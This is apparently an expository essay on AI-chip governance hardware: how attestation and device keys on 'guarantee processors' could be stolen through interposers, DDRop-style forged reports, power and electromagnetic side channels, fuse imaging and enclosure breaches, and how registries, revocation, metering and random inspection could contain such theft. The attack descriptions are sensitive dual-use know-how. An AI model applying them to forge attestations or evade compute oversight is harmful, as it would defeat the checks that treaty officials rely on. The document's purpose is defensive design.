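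To forge a report, the owner starts a virtual machine with software of his choice. He discards the writes that should initialise its page tables, the lists that translate memory addresses, and so gains access to Intel's record of what the machine started with. He replaces this record with that of approved software, and Intel's attestation system signs the replacement. Cryptographic integrity doesn't prevent this, because it detects changes made under a different encryption key, and this record uses the key of the owner's own virtual machine. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models.

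For a guarantee processor, DDRop may be the most important of the four. A designer could protect the attestation key from extraction but still leave the boot record, the training log or the rules in memory that the owner can control, and the processor would then use the key to sign false statements.

### Keys that leak through power and electromagnetic signals

An interposer needs a bus outside the processor, but other attacks work even if all the secret data stays inside. In *A Side Journey to Titan* (2021), Victor Lomné and Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed how they copied the private key from a Google Titan Security Key, a small device with an NXP security chip, used for logging in to websites. They opened the case and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions during about 6,000 ECDSA signatures. The attack required roughly ten hours with the device and about $12,000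 of equipment.

The recordings revealed only a few bits of the random number *k* for some of the signatures, but that was enough to calculate the private key. Lomné and Roche had first studied a smart card with a similar NXP chip, on which they could choose the key. The owner of an AI chip can practise on spare chips in the same way.

Secret-independent code does not prevent this kind of leak, because the values inside the processor still depend on the key. A wire that changes from 0 to 1 draws slightly more current than one that stays at 0. A simple model of the power draw when a processor handles a value *x* is:

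power = *a* × (number of ones in *x*) + *b* + noise

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the chip. The effect of *x* may be far smaller than the noise, but the noise averages out over many recordings. If the noise is 50 times as large as the effect, averaging 10,000 recordings reduces it to half the size of the effect.

An attacker can also test a key one byte at a time. For each of the byte's 256 possible values, he predicts how the chip's power draw should vary with the input and compares the predictions with his recordings. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes, so he needs to test 4,096 values in total, whereas trying every complete key would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts.

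### What masking adds

Masking breaks the link between the secret and any single value inside the chip. The program splits a secret bit *a* into two shares:

*a* = *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₂

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The program picks *a*₁ at random for each run and calculates *a*₂ from *a* and *a*₁. Each share on its own is a random bit, so the average power draw while the processor handles one of them does not depend on *a*.

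The program must then calculate without ever putting the shares back together. To multiply two masked bits *a* and *b*, it picks another random bit *r* and computes:

*c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *r*

*c*₂ = ((*r* ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂) ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁) ⊕ *a*₂*b*₂

The result *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ equals *ab* whatever order the terms are combined in, but the order affects security. If a compiler first combined *a*₁*b*₂ with *a*₂*b*₂, the intermediate value would be *ab*₂, and the chip's power draw while handling it would depend on the secret *a*.

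The hardware can undo masking too. If the processor loads *a*₂ into the register that held *a*₁, whether the register changes depends on *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₂, which is *a*. A proof about the source code would not reveal this leak, because it happens in the circuit, so the builder has to measure the finished chip.

An attacker can also combine measurements from the moments when the chip handles each of the two shares. Using more shares makes this harder because, with enough noise, the number of recordings the attacker needs grows roughly exponentially with the number of shares. The number of products in each multiplication grows with the square of the number of shares. ML-DSA is particularly hard to mask because it mixes modular arithmetic with operations on individual bits, and the two require different ways of splitting a secret.

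HACL* is not masked, but OpenTitan has masked circuits for AES and a keyed hash, so a builder may have to weigh verified software against hardware that leaks less. For the attestation key, the builder could limit how often the chip signs. At one signature a day, collecting the 6,000 signatures that Lomné and Roche used would take more than 16 years. The limit would have to survive restarts, and masking would still be needed against attackers who can learn more from each signature.

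The device secret needs different treatment because the chip uses it at every start. If a chip boots as quickly as the DICE* test board, its owner could restart it about 96,000 times a day. But comparing predictions with recordings works best with many different inputs, which here are hashes of L0. The owner can supply as many hashes as he wants if the chip measures L0 without checking its signature, but only those of signed versions if the fixed code checks the signature before it uses the secret.

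### Reading fuses with laboratory tools

Fuses keep their contents when the power is off, so an attacker can take a chip apart to read them. Raspberry Pi hid a secret in the fuses of its RP2350, a microcontroller with secure boot, and offered a prize for extracting it. In January 2025 the company announced several winners, most of whom disturbed the chip while it was running, using voltage changes or a laser.

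A team from the security company IOActive read the fuses directly. They removed layers of the chip and scanned it with a focused ion beam, which chip manufacturers use to inspect and repair circuits. Programmed fuses looked different from unprogrammed ones in the image. IOActive estimated that an attacker with access to the equipment could extract the data in days.

The basic method could not tell apart the two fuses in a neighbouring pair. A dark pair meant that both bits were 0, and a bright pair meant that at least one was 1. If a random 256-bit secret filled both fuses of every pair, about 152 bits of uncertainty would remain on average, far too many to search. If the secret used only one fuse in each pair and the other was blank, the image would reveal all of it. IOActive suspected that further work could separate the pairs, so designers should expect filling both fuses to hinder an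 attacker but not to guarantee secrecy.

The attack required no flaw in the code and would have worked equally well against DICE*. It destroyed the chip, but an attacker who only wants to sign false statements doesn't need the chip afterwards.

### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) measures tiny manufacturing differences in a chip to produce a value unique to that chip, so the secret doesn't have to be stored permanently. A common type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. When powered on, each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way each time. The chip corrects the few that don't and turns the result into a key. While the chip is off, there are no programmed fuses for an ion beam to image. The factory also doesn't have to generate the secret, so it doesn't need to keep a list that someone could steal.

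This protection ends when the chip uses the key. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key then passes along wires and into registers, where an attacker may be able to read it with microscopic probes or a laser. A PUF that can generate many different keys helps only partly, because decrypting stored data requires the same key every time.

One proposal is to build a physical unclonable function (PUF) into the enclosure. The PUF would generate the key from measurements of a conductive mesh in the wall, placed so that nobody could reach the wires and registers without damaging the mesh and destroying the key. Unlike active sensors, the mesh would need no battery. But generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks unless active sensors also monitor the enclosure.

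An enclosure PUF is better suited to protecting an attestation key than to disabling an AI chip. To disable the chip, it must encrypt something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. If all chips use the same firmware, one employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy that works on all of them. Attestation keys avoid this problem because each chip has a different one.

### Enclosures and the highest FIPS 140 level

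A tamper-evident enclosure relies on inspectors to notice a break-in. It can use seals and cameras, like those used to monitor nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently break some Cold War seals, but that it would be difficult to do this undetected on a large share of the chips in a data centre. The weakness for key theft is that an owner can copy a key and sign false statements until the next inspection.

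A tamper-responsive enclosure is designed to erase the key before an attacker reaches it. Its sensors might measure the electrical resistance or capacitance of a mesh, how radio waves reflect inside the box, or sudden changes in voltage, temperature and light. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone disconnects the power. To disable the AI chip as well, Petrie and Aarne suggest a surge from capacitors or a small charge of nanothermite, which burns very hot, as alternatives to blowing fuses.

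Cooling makes protective enclosures harder to build for AI chips than for the small security devices that have used them for decades. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling needs openings, which designers could fill with metal foam to block any straight path inside. Liquid cooling needs pipes through the enclosure wall or a heat exchanger in it. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to fit, but it gives an attacker more surface to work on and access to several chips with one successful break-in. It is also more likely to need opening for repairs.

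The US and Canadian governments certify cryptographic devices under the FIPS 140 standard. At level 4, the highest, the enclosure must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase unprotected keys. The device must also cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but their makers publish little about how they work. It is hard to tell whether the devices have withstood serious attempts or capable attackers have kept quiet about breaking them.

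Even a strong enclosure doesn't protect against commands that give away the key. In 2001 Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from the IBM 4758, whose hardware had the highest rating, without damaging its enclosure. They did it by sending a sequence of permitted commands. The builder of a guarantee processor would need to analyse its commands as carefully as its enclosure.

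Petrie and Aarne, who think that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, find the cost for each additional device difficult to estimate. That cost determines how useful the enclosure is against an owner who wants to convert many chips. If developing an attack costs *F* and each attempt costs *c*, a state that succeeds with probability *p* and ruins a chip worth *V* when it fails must expect to spend the following on *n* successes:

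total cost = *F* + *n* × (*c* + (1 − *p*) × *V*) / *p*

Suppose *F* is $50 million, *c* is $5,000, *V* is $30,000 and the state wants to convert 100,000 chips. If every attempt succeeds, it pays $550 million. If a fifth of the attempts trigger the response and ruin the chip, it pays about $1.4 billion. Both totals are less than half the $3 billion that the chips cost. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for an AI chip in such an enclosure. Treaty negotiators will have to guess them until someone pays independent laboratories to attack samples and report their time, expenses and failures.

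### What applies to a guarantee processor with on-die memory

The interposers used in WireTap and TEE.fail could not take keys from a guarantee processor that keeps its secrets and working memory on its own die, because no memory module would carry the keys and there would be no slot for the interposer. The difference between Intel and AMD processors supports this. Intel's SGX and TDX hold attestation keys in main memory, where Chuang and colleagues could reach them. AMD uses a separate security processor to sign attestation reports, and the keys that Chuang and colleagues took from an AMD server belonged to software in the virtual machine.

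Fabricked shows that moving the key is not enough. AMD's security processor wrote its access rules to main memory, but a malicious configuration caused those writes to be discarded while the system reported no problem. The attacker could then obtain forged attestation reports. A guarantee processor should therefore keep its access rules, boot record and counters on the die with the key.

The training log, which could reach about 30 megabytes, might have to go into external memory, where an owner could restore an old copy or discard an update. Encrypting each write with a fresh nonce would hide repetitions. The processor could detect old data by arranging hashes of the log in a tree and keeping only the top hash on the die. With 64-byte blocks and eight branches per node, the tree would have seven levels. Server manufacturers gave up stronger protection partly because they wanted to encrypt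 up to a terabyte at high speed. A guarantee processor can do the extra work because it has far less data to protect.

In current designs, the AI chip's own memory sits in the same package as the chip, so an attacker has no slot in which to insert a board. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating all traffic to and from this memory would take about 11 per cent of an H100's computing power. That is a lot of computing power for a defence that would still need a separate check for freshness.

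A guarantee processor is fully exposed to power and electromagnetic leaks, since they come from circuits on the die. A busy AI chip beside it would produce a lot of electrical noise, but the owner can leave the AI chip idle while taking measurements. The enclosure may keep a probe at a distance, but it does less to prevent power measurements because the power supply has to enter from outside. The designer would need to filter or regulate the supply inside the enclosure.

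Attacks on fuses, wires and registers also apply. These parts should be harder to read on an advanced chip than on the RP2350 because the advanced chip has smaller features. A guarantee processor on a network card may use an older manufacturing process, which would probably make its circuits easier to probe.

Researchers have shown on three Arm processors that an attacker can keep on-chip SRAM powered while the rest of the chip restarts. They recovered the contents of caches, registers and internal memory without errors. A tamper response that only cuts the main power could therefore leave the keys in place. The tamper circuit has to overwrite them, and it needs enough stored energy inside the enclosure to finish after the owner has disconnected all other power.

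## What each stolen key breaks and how to contain it

A guarantee processor's functions rely on different keys, and some rely on no secret inside the chip, so an owner who copies a key out of his chip does not gain control of everything the chip does.

| Function | Thief has the device secret | Thief has only the attestation key | Thief has enough update signing keys | Owner replaces the stored public keys |
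|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Update check | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Rollback protection, counter in fuses | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Rollback protection, counter in external memory | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation | Fails | Fails | Holds if the official has her own list of approved hashes | Holds if the official has her own list of approved hashes |

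The chip uses only public keys to check signatures before it starts or installs code. Someone who knows every secret in the chip still needs *k* of the *n* update signing keys, or a way to overwrite the public keys, to get their own code accepted.

A counter in fuses also needs only protection from change, not a secret. A thief with *k* signing keys doesn't have to lower the counter, because he can sign the old code again with a higher version number. If the counter is in external memory, a thief who knows the device secret can write an old version number, or a lower count of operations, and compute a matching tag.

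Attestation fails once the thief has the attestation key or a secret from which he can derive it. Stolen update signing keys do less damage to attestation, because the chip still reports the correct hash of the thief's firmware. To detect that firmware, the official must compare the hash with those of firmware she has checked herself. If she accepts any firmware with *k* valid signatures, she will accept the thief's too.

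Stealing the device secret doesn't by itself remove the AI chip's restrictions, because the chip still runs approved code. But if the owner also glitches the signature check, he can run altered firmware on the chip and answer the official's requests from a laptop that holds the copied key. The certificate, nonce and firmware hash in his answer will all match what the official expects.

### How one key can speak for many chips

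Someone with a copy of a chip's key can sign statements about any amount of work, even though the chip itself can do only a limited number of operations per second. The damage depends on which statements the verifier accepts from a single key.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key that was unique to one machine, but they could use it to sign forged reports on any processor. Many blockchain networks admit any machine with an acceptable attestation, wherever it is, so an attacker with one stolen key can get them to admit a machine that doesn't exist.

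The method for counting training compute has a similar weakness. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, the chip that exports a model signs a log for the whole cluster. An owner with that chip's key could train on 30,000 chips and sign a log that lists 300, without tampering with any other chip. To prevent this, the official could require every registered chip to sign its own count for the period, then compare the total with the developer's claims. The owner would then need to alter each chip whose work he wanted to hide, or steal its key.

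A thief who obtains the session keys held by one chip can also read and forge encrypted traffic from every chip that sends to it. AI workloads often send the same data to many chips, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their past messages with a private key, which would expose forgeries but would not stop the thief from reading the traffic.

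How far a theft spreads also depends on how the manufacturer assigns keys:

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key shared by a product line | Speak for every chip in the line | A new key in every chip |
| Attestation key unique to one chip | Speak for that chip | Re-keying or retiring one chip |
| Manufacturer's certifying key | Certify chips that do not exist | New certificates for all chips, but no new keys inside them |

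Secret Network, a blockchain system for private contracts, shows the danger of a shared key. All its validators, the machines that run the network, store the same master key in SGX enclaves. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract one node's private key and then obtained the master key without needing to forge an attestation. This exposed the whole network's confidential data.

Sharing a key also makes theft much cheaper. Under the invented figures from the discussion of enclosures, an owner would pay at least $550 million to extract unique keys from 100,000 chips, but just over $50 million to extract one shared key. Nearly all of that $50 million would go to developing the attack.

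The best protection against a stolen manufacturer's certifying key is a separate record of which chips exist. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of devices and their owners, mainly to support inspections. If the registry also contained each chip's public key, recorded at the factory, an official could reject any certificate for an unlisted chip. After a theft, the manufacturer could sign the recorded public keys again with a new certifying key. Nobody would have to visit the chips, but every verifier would have to stop trusting the old certifying key.

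### Noticing a copied key and cutting it off

The first containment measure is to give each chip its own key, because the other measures depend on it. For example, an official can't revoke one chip's key if a million other chips share it.

The next measure is to check whether two machines are using the same attestation key. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public registry that would record who issued each key and when, so that a verifier could notice duplicates. A duplicate may be innocent on cloud servers, because several virtual machines can share one key. It would be much more suspicious if each guarantee processor had its own key.

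A registry of keys doesn't reveal a thief who signs with a copied key in place of the original chip. To make this detectable, each statement could include a hash of the chip's previous statement. If the chip and the thief both sign, the official soon receives two statements containing the same hash. This works well against an outsider who steals a key from an honest owner, but a dishonest owner can prevent the original chip from answering.

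If an owner forges statements with the device secret, an inspector could still catch him by connecting directly to the chip and asking for the hash of its last statement. If the latest statement the official has on file has a different hash, something other than the chip may have signed it. The chip would have to keep its hash in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, even with the device secret.

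Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any chip that goes silent. This helps when an enclosure has detected a break-in and erased the key, but not when the key has been stolen, because the thief can use it to send the signal.

Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen key is useful. If certificates last 30 days and the issuer refuses to renew one, the thief can use the key for at most another 30 days. But before renewing a certificate, the issuer must ask for something besides a signature from the key, such as a recent inspection, or the thief can renew it as easily as the chip can.

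Revocation is faster if the verifier's list is up to date. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists, so a verifier with the current list should reject the fake attestations. The sample verification tool supplied with the bot contains an old list and still accepts them. An inspector who works offline could easily end up using an old list too, so her software should reject any list older than, say, a week.

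Intel knew about this key because researchers had announced the attack. A state that extracted a key to cheat on a treaty would keep the theft secret, so nobody would know to revoke the key. A state that could revoke keys on its own could make its rivals' chips appear untrustworthy, so revocation needs joint approval, as updates do.

After a revocation, the official must decide which of the chip's earlier statements to believe. The key-reveal rule in the Tamarin model showed that those she accepted before the theft remain sound. But a thief can write any date into a statement, so she needs her own record of when each one arrived. If she can't establish when the theft happened, she may have to disregard every statement received since the chip last passed inspection.

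### Giving a repaired chip new keys

A chip that uses DICE gets a new attestation key whenever its firmware changes. The firmware has a first layer, L0, and a main layer, L1. The chip derives a value, *C*, from its device secret, *U*, and the hash of L0. Whether a firmware change shuts out a thief depends on whether he stole the attestation key, *C* or *U*.

| What the thief has | After an update to L1 | After an update to L0 |
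|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Cannot derive the new key | Cannot derive the new key |
| *C* | Can derive the new key | Cannot derive the new key |
| *U* | Can derive the new key | Can derive the new key |

Firmware hashes are public, so a thief who knows *U* can calculate the new keys as soon as an update appears, and no firmware update will shut him out. In the other cases, the official must also stop accepting the old firmware, because the thief can still sign statements with the old key.

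Replacing a stolen key does little good if the flaw that exposed it remains. Rezabek and colleagues explain that an Intel processor derives its certification key partly from the security level of its firmware, so an update that raises the level produces a new key. But these updates cannot fix the weakness in memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited, so an owner who extracted the old key could extract the new one in the same way.

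In a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asks whether an operator could combine re-provisioning with a physical audit and a lock. This makes sense for a machine whose flaw cannot be repaired, because it removes the attacker's access, but someone other than the suspected owner must have custody of the machine.

If the thief has *U*, the chip needs a new device secret or the owner must replace the chip. A designer could leave some fuses blank so that the chip can generate and store a new secret later. Inspectors would have to be present to record the new public key when the chip generates it, because the thief has every secret the chip held before, and no message over the network can prove that it came from the chip rather than the thief.

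### Proving where a chip is

If attackers need physical access to steal keys, a verifier can try to trust only machines in places that attackers cannot enter. Chuang and colleagues report that many of the affected services seem to have moved towards such checks since TEE.fail. A stricter option is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure places.

Rezabek and colleagues designed such a check for confidential virtual machines. It combines the processor's attestation with evidence from the server's TPM, which the cloud provider certifies. In the stronger version of the design:

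1. The server records hashes of its start-up code and hypervisor in the TPM.
2. The TPM allows the use of a particular signing key only if these hashes have the approved values.
3. The virtual machine includes a hash of the matching public key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks both sets of signatures, the hash of the public key, and whether the two reports agree about the software.

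This prevents an operator from running a virtual machine at home while relaying TPM evidence from an honest server in a data centre. The researchers proved this property in a formal model and built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors.

Their proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signatures, but a thief with a stolen Intel key can. He might rent a genuine cloud server, obtain valid TPM evidence there, and forge a report that contains the right hash. So the verifier also needs to check that the processor named in the report belongs to the provider. According to Flashbots, an Ethereum research company where several of the paper's authors work, Google now publishes a registry in which anyone can look up a processor's unique identifier. Intel's certificate includes this identifier, so a report signed with a key stolen from a machine outside Google would fail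 the check.

Like the ownership certificates from Intel and AMD, these methods don't help against an owner who attacks his own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the damage to a cloud provider's reputation would outweigh any gain from such an attack, but this is much less plausible for a state that wants to evade a treaty. Some providers are also hard to check. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls Microsoft's attestation service a "proprietary black box" whose signature users must trust.

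A treaty would need someone other than the owner to vouch for the hardware's location. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests an outside party that certifies the site and uses intrusion detection to notice physical access. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of that name, is a possible model for sharing this task. According to zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, the alliance keeps a public registry of hardware identifiers and the facilities where the machines run. Several members check and sign each entry, and nobody can delete one. Under a treaty, inspectors from rival states could check and sign the entries.

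Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could prove their approximate location. One way is to measure how quickly a chip answers, since a signal cannot travel faster than light. But a fast answer shows only that the key is nearby. An owner could move the chip abroad and leave its key on a laptop in the original building.

### Measurements that do not depend on the key

Power use is a useful check because an owner can't change a meter reading with a stolen key. A cluster of 30,000 1,200-watt chips draws 36 megawatts, before cooling. A meter that inspectors installed on the building's supply would show that load even if the chips' statements listed them as idle. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker has to falsify every independent source of data to avoid detection. Power readings alone can't show whether a busy cluster was doing permitted work, and inspectors can't meter a data centre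 they don't know about.

Aarne and Petrie add several measures that would make it harder to steal a key unnoticed. Chips could record when they lose power, and their owners would have to explain the gaps. Cameras from a trusted supplier could watch the racks without revealing what the chips compute. Owners would also have to send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction. Otherwise, an owner could extract a key by reading the chip's fuses under a microscope, which destroys the chip, and then report the chip as broken. The registry should revoke the key of any chip that its owner cannot produce.

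### How many chips to inspect

Physical inspection can reveal broken seals, added circuits and missing chips. If an owner has altered *m* of *N* chips and inspectors choose *s* at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is approximately:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*/*N*)^*m*

This assumes that they recognise every altered chip they inspect. With 50 altered chips among 100,000, checking 1,000 gives:

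1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

The chance is about 39 per cent. Checking 5,000 raises it to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Aarne and Petrie use the same formula for testing new chips at the factory. If testers examine one device in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Their footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the chance that no compromised device is sampled.

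The number of inspections needed falls quickly as cheating grows:

| Altered chips among 100,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 |
| 50 | About 5,800 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 10,000 | About 30 |

This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the probability of finding at least one of the 50 by checking 5,000 chips is about 72 per cent. If they recognise a tenth, it falls to 22 per cent. An owner who extracts a key by measuring the chip's power supply from outside may leave no mark, in which case inspectors will find nothing in an ordinary inspection, however many chips they check. Comparing the chip's last statement with the official's records may then be the only way to discover the theft.

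Inspectors must also choose chips unpredictably, or the owner will move the altered ones elsewhere. They should draw the sample from the registry and treat a chip as altered if the owner can't show it to them.

### Large-scale cheating and stolen weights

A treaty on large training runs can tolerate a few stolen keys if each chip's work has to be accounted for separately. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. If the owner has visibly altered all 29,000 in a population of 100,000, inspecting ten chips at random has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

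If one chip can sign for the whole run, however, the owner needs to alter only that chip, and even 5,000 inspections have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Requiring a separate statement from every chip therefore does more to expose large-scale cheating than inspecting thousands of extra chips.

Protecting a model's weights is harder because one compromised chip may be enough to leak them. With a stolen attestation key, a thief could pose as a genuine chip and ask the developer's system for the encrypted weights and a key to decrypt them. Revoking the attestation key afterwards would stop further requests but would not recover the weights.

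The developer can reduce this risk by sending weights only to a short list of chips in guarded places and setting up those chips' decryption keys under supervision. A large model usually runs on many chips, so the system can also give each chip only the part it needs. A thief would then have to compromise several chips or find one that receives the missing parts from the others. These measures don't help if the thief steals a decryption key from a chip that already has access to the whole model.
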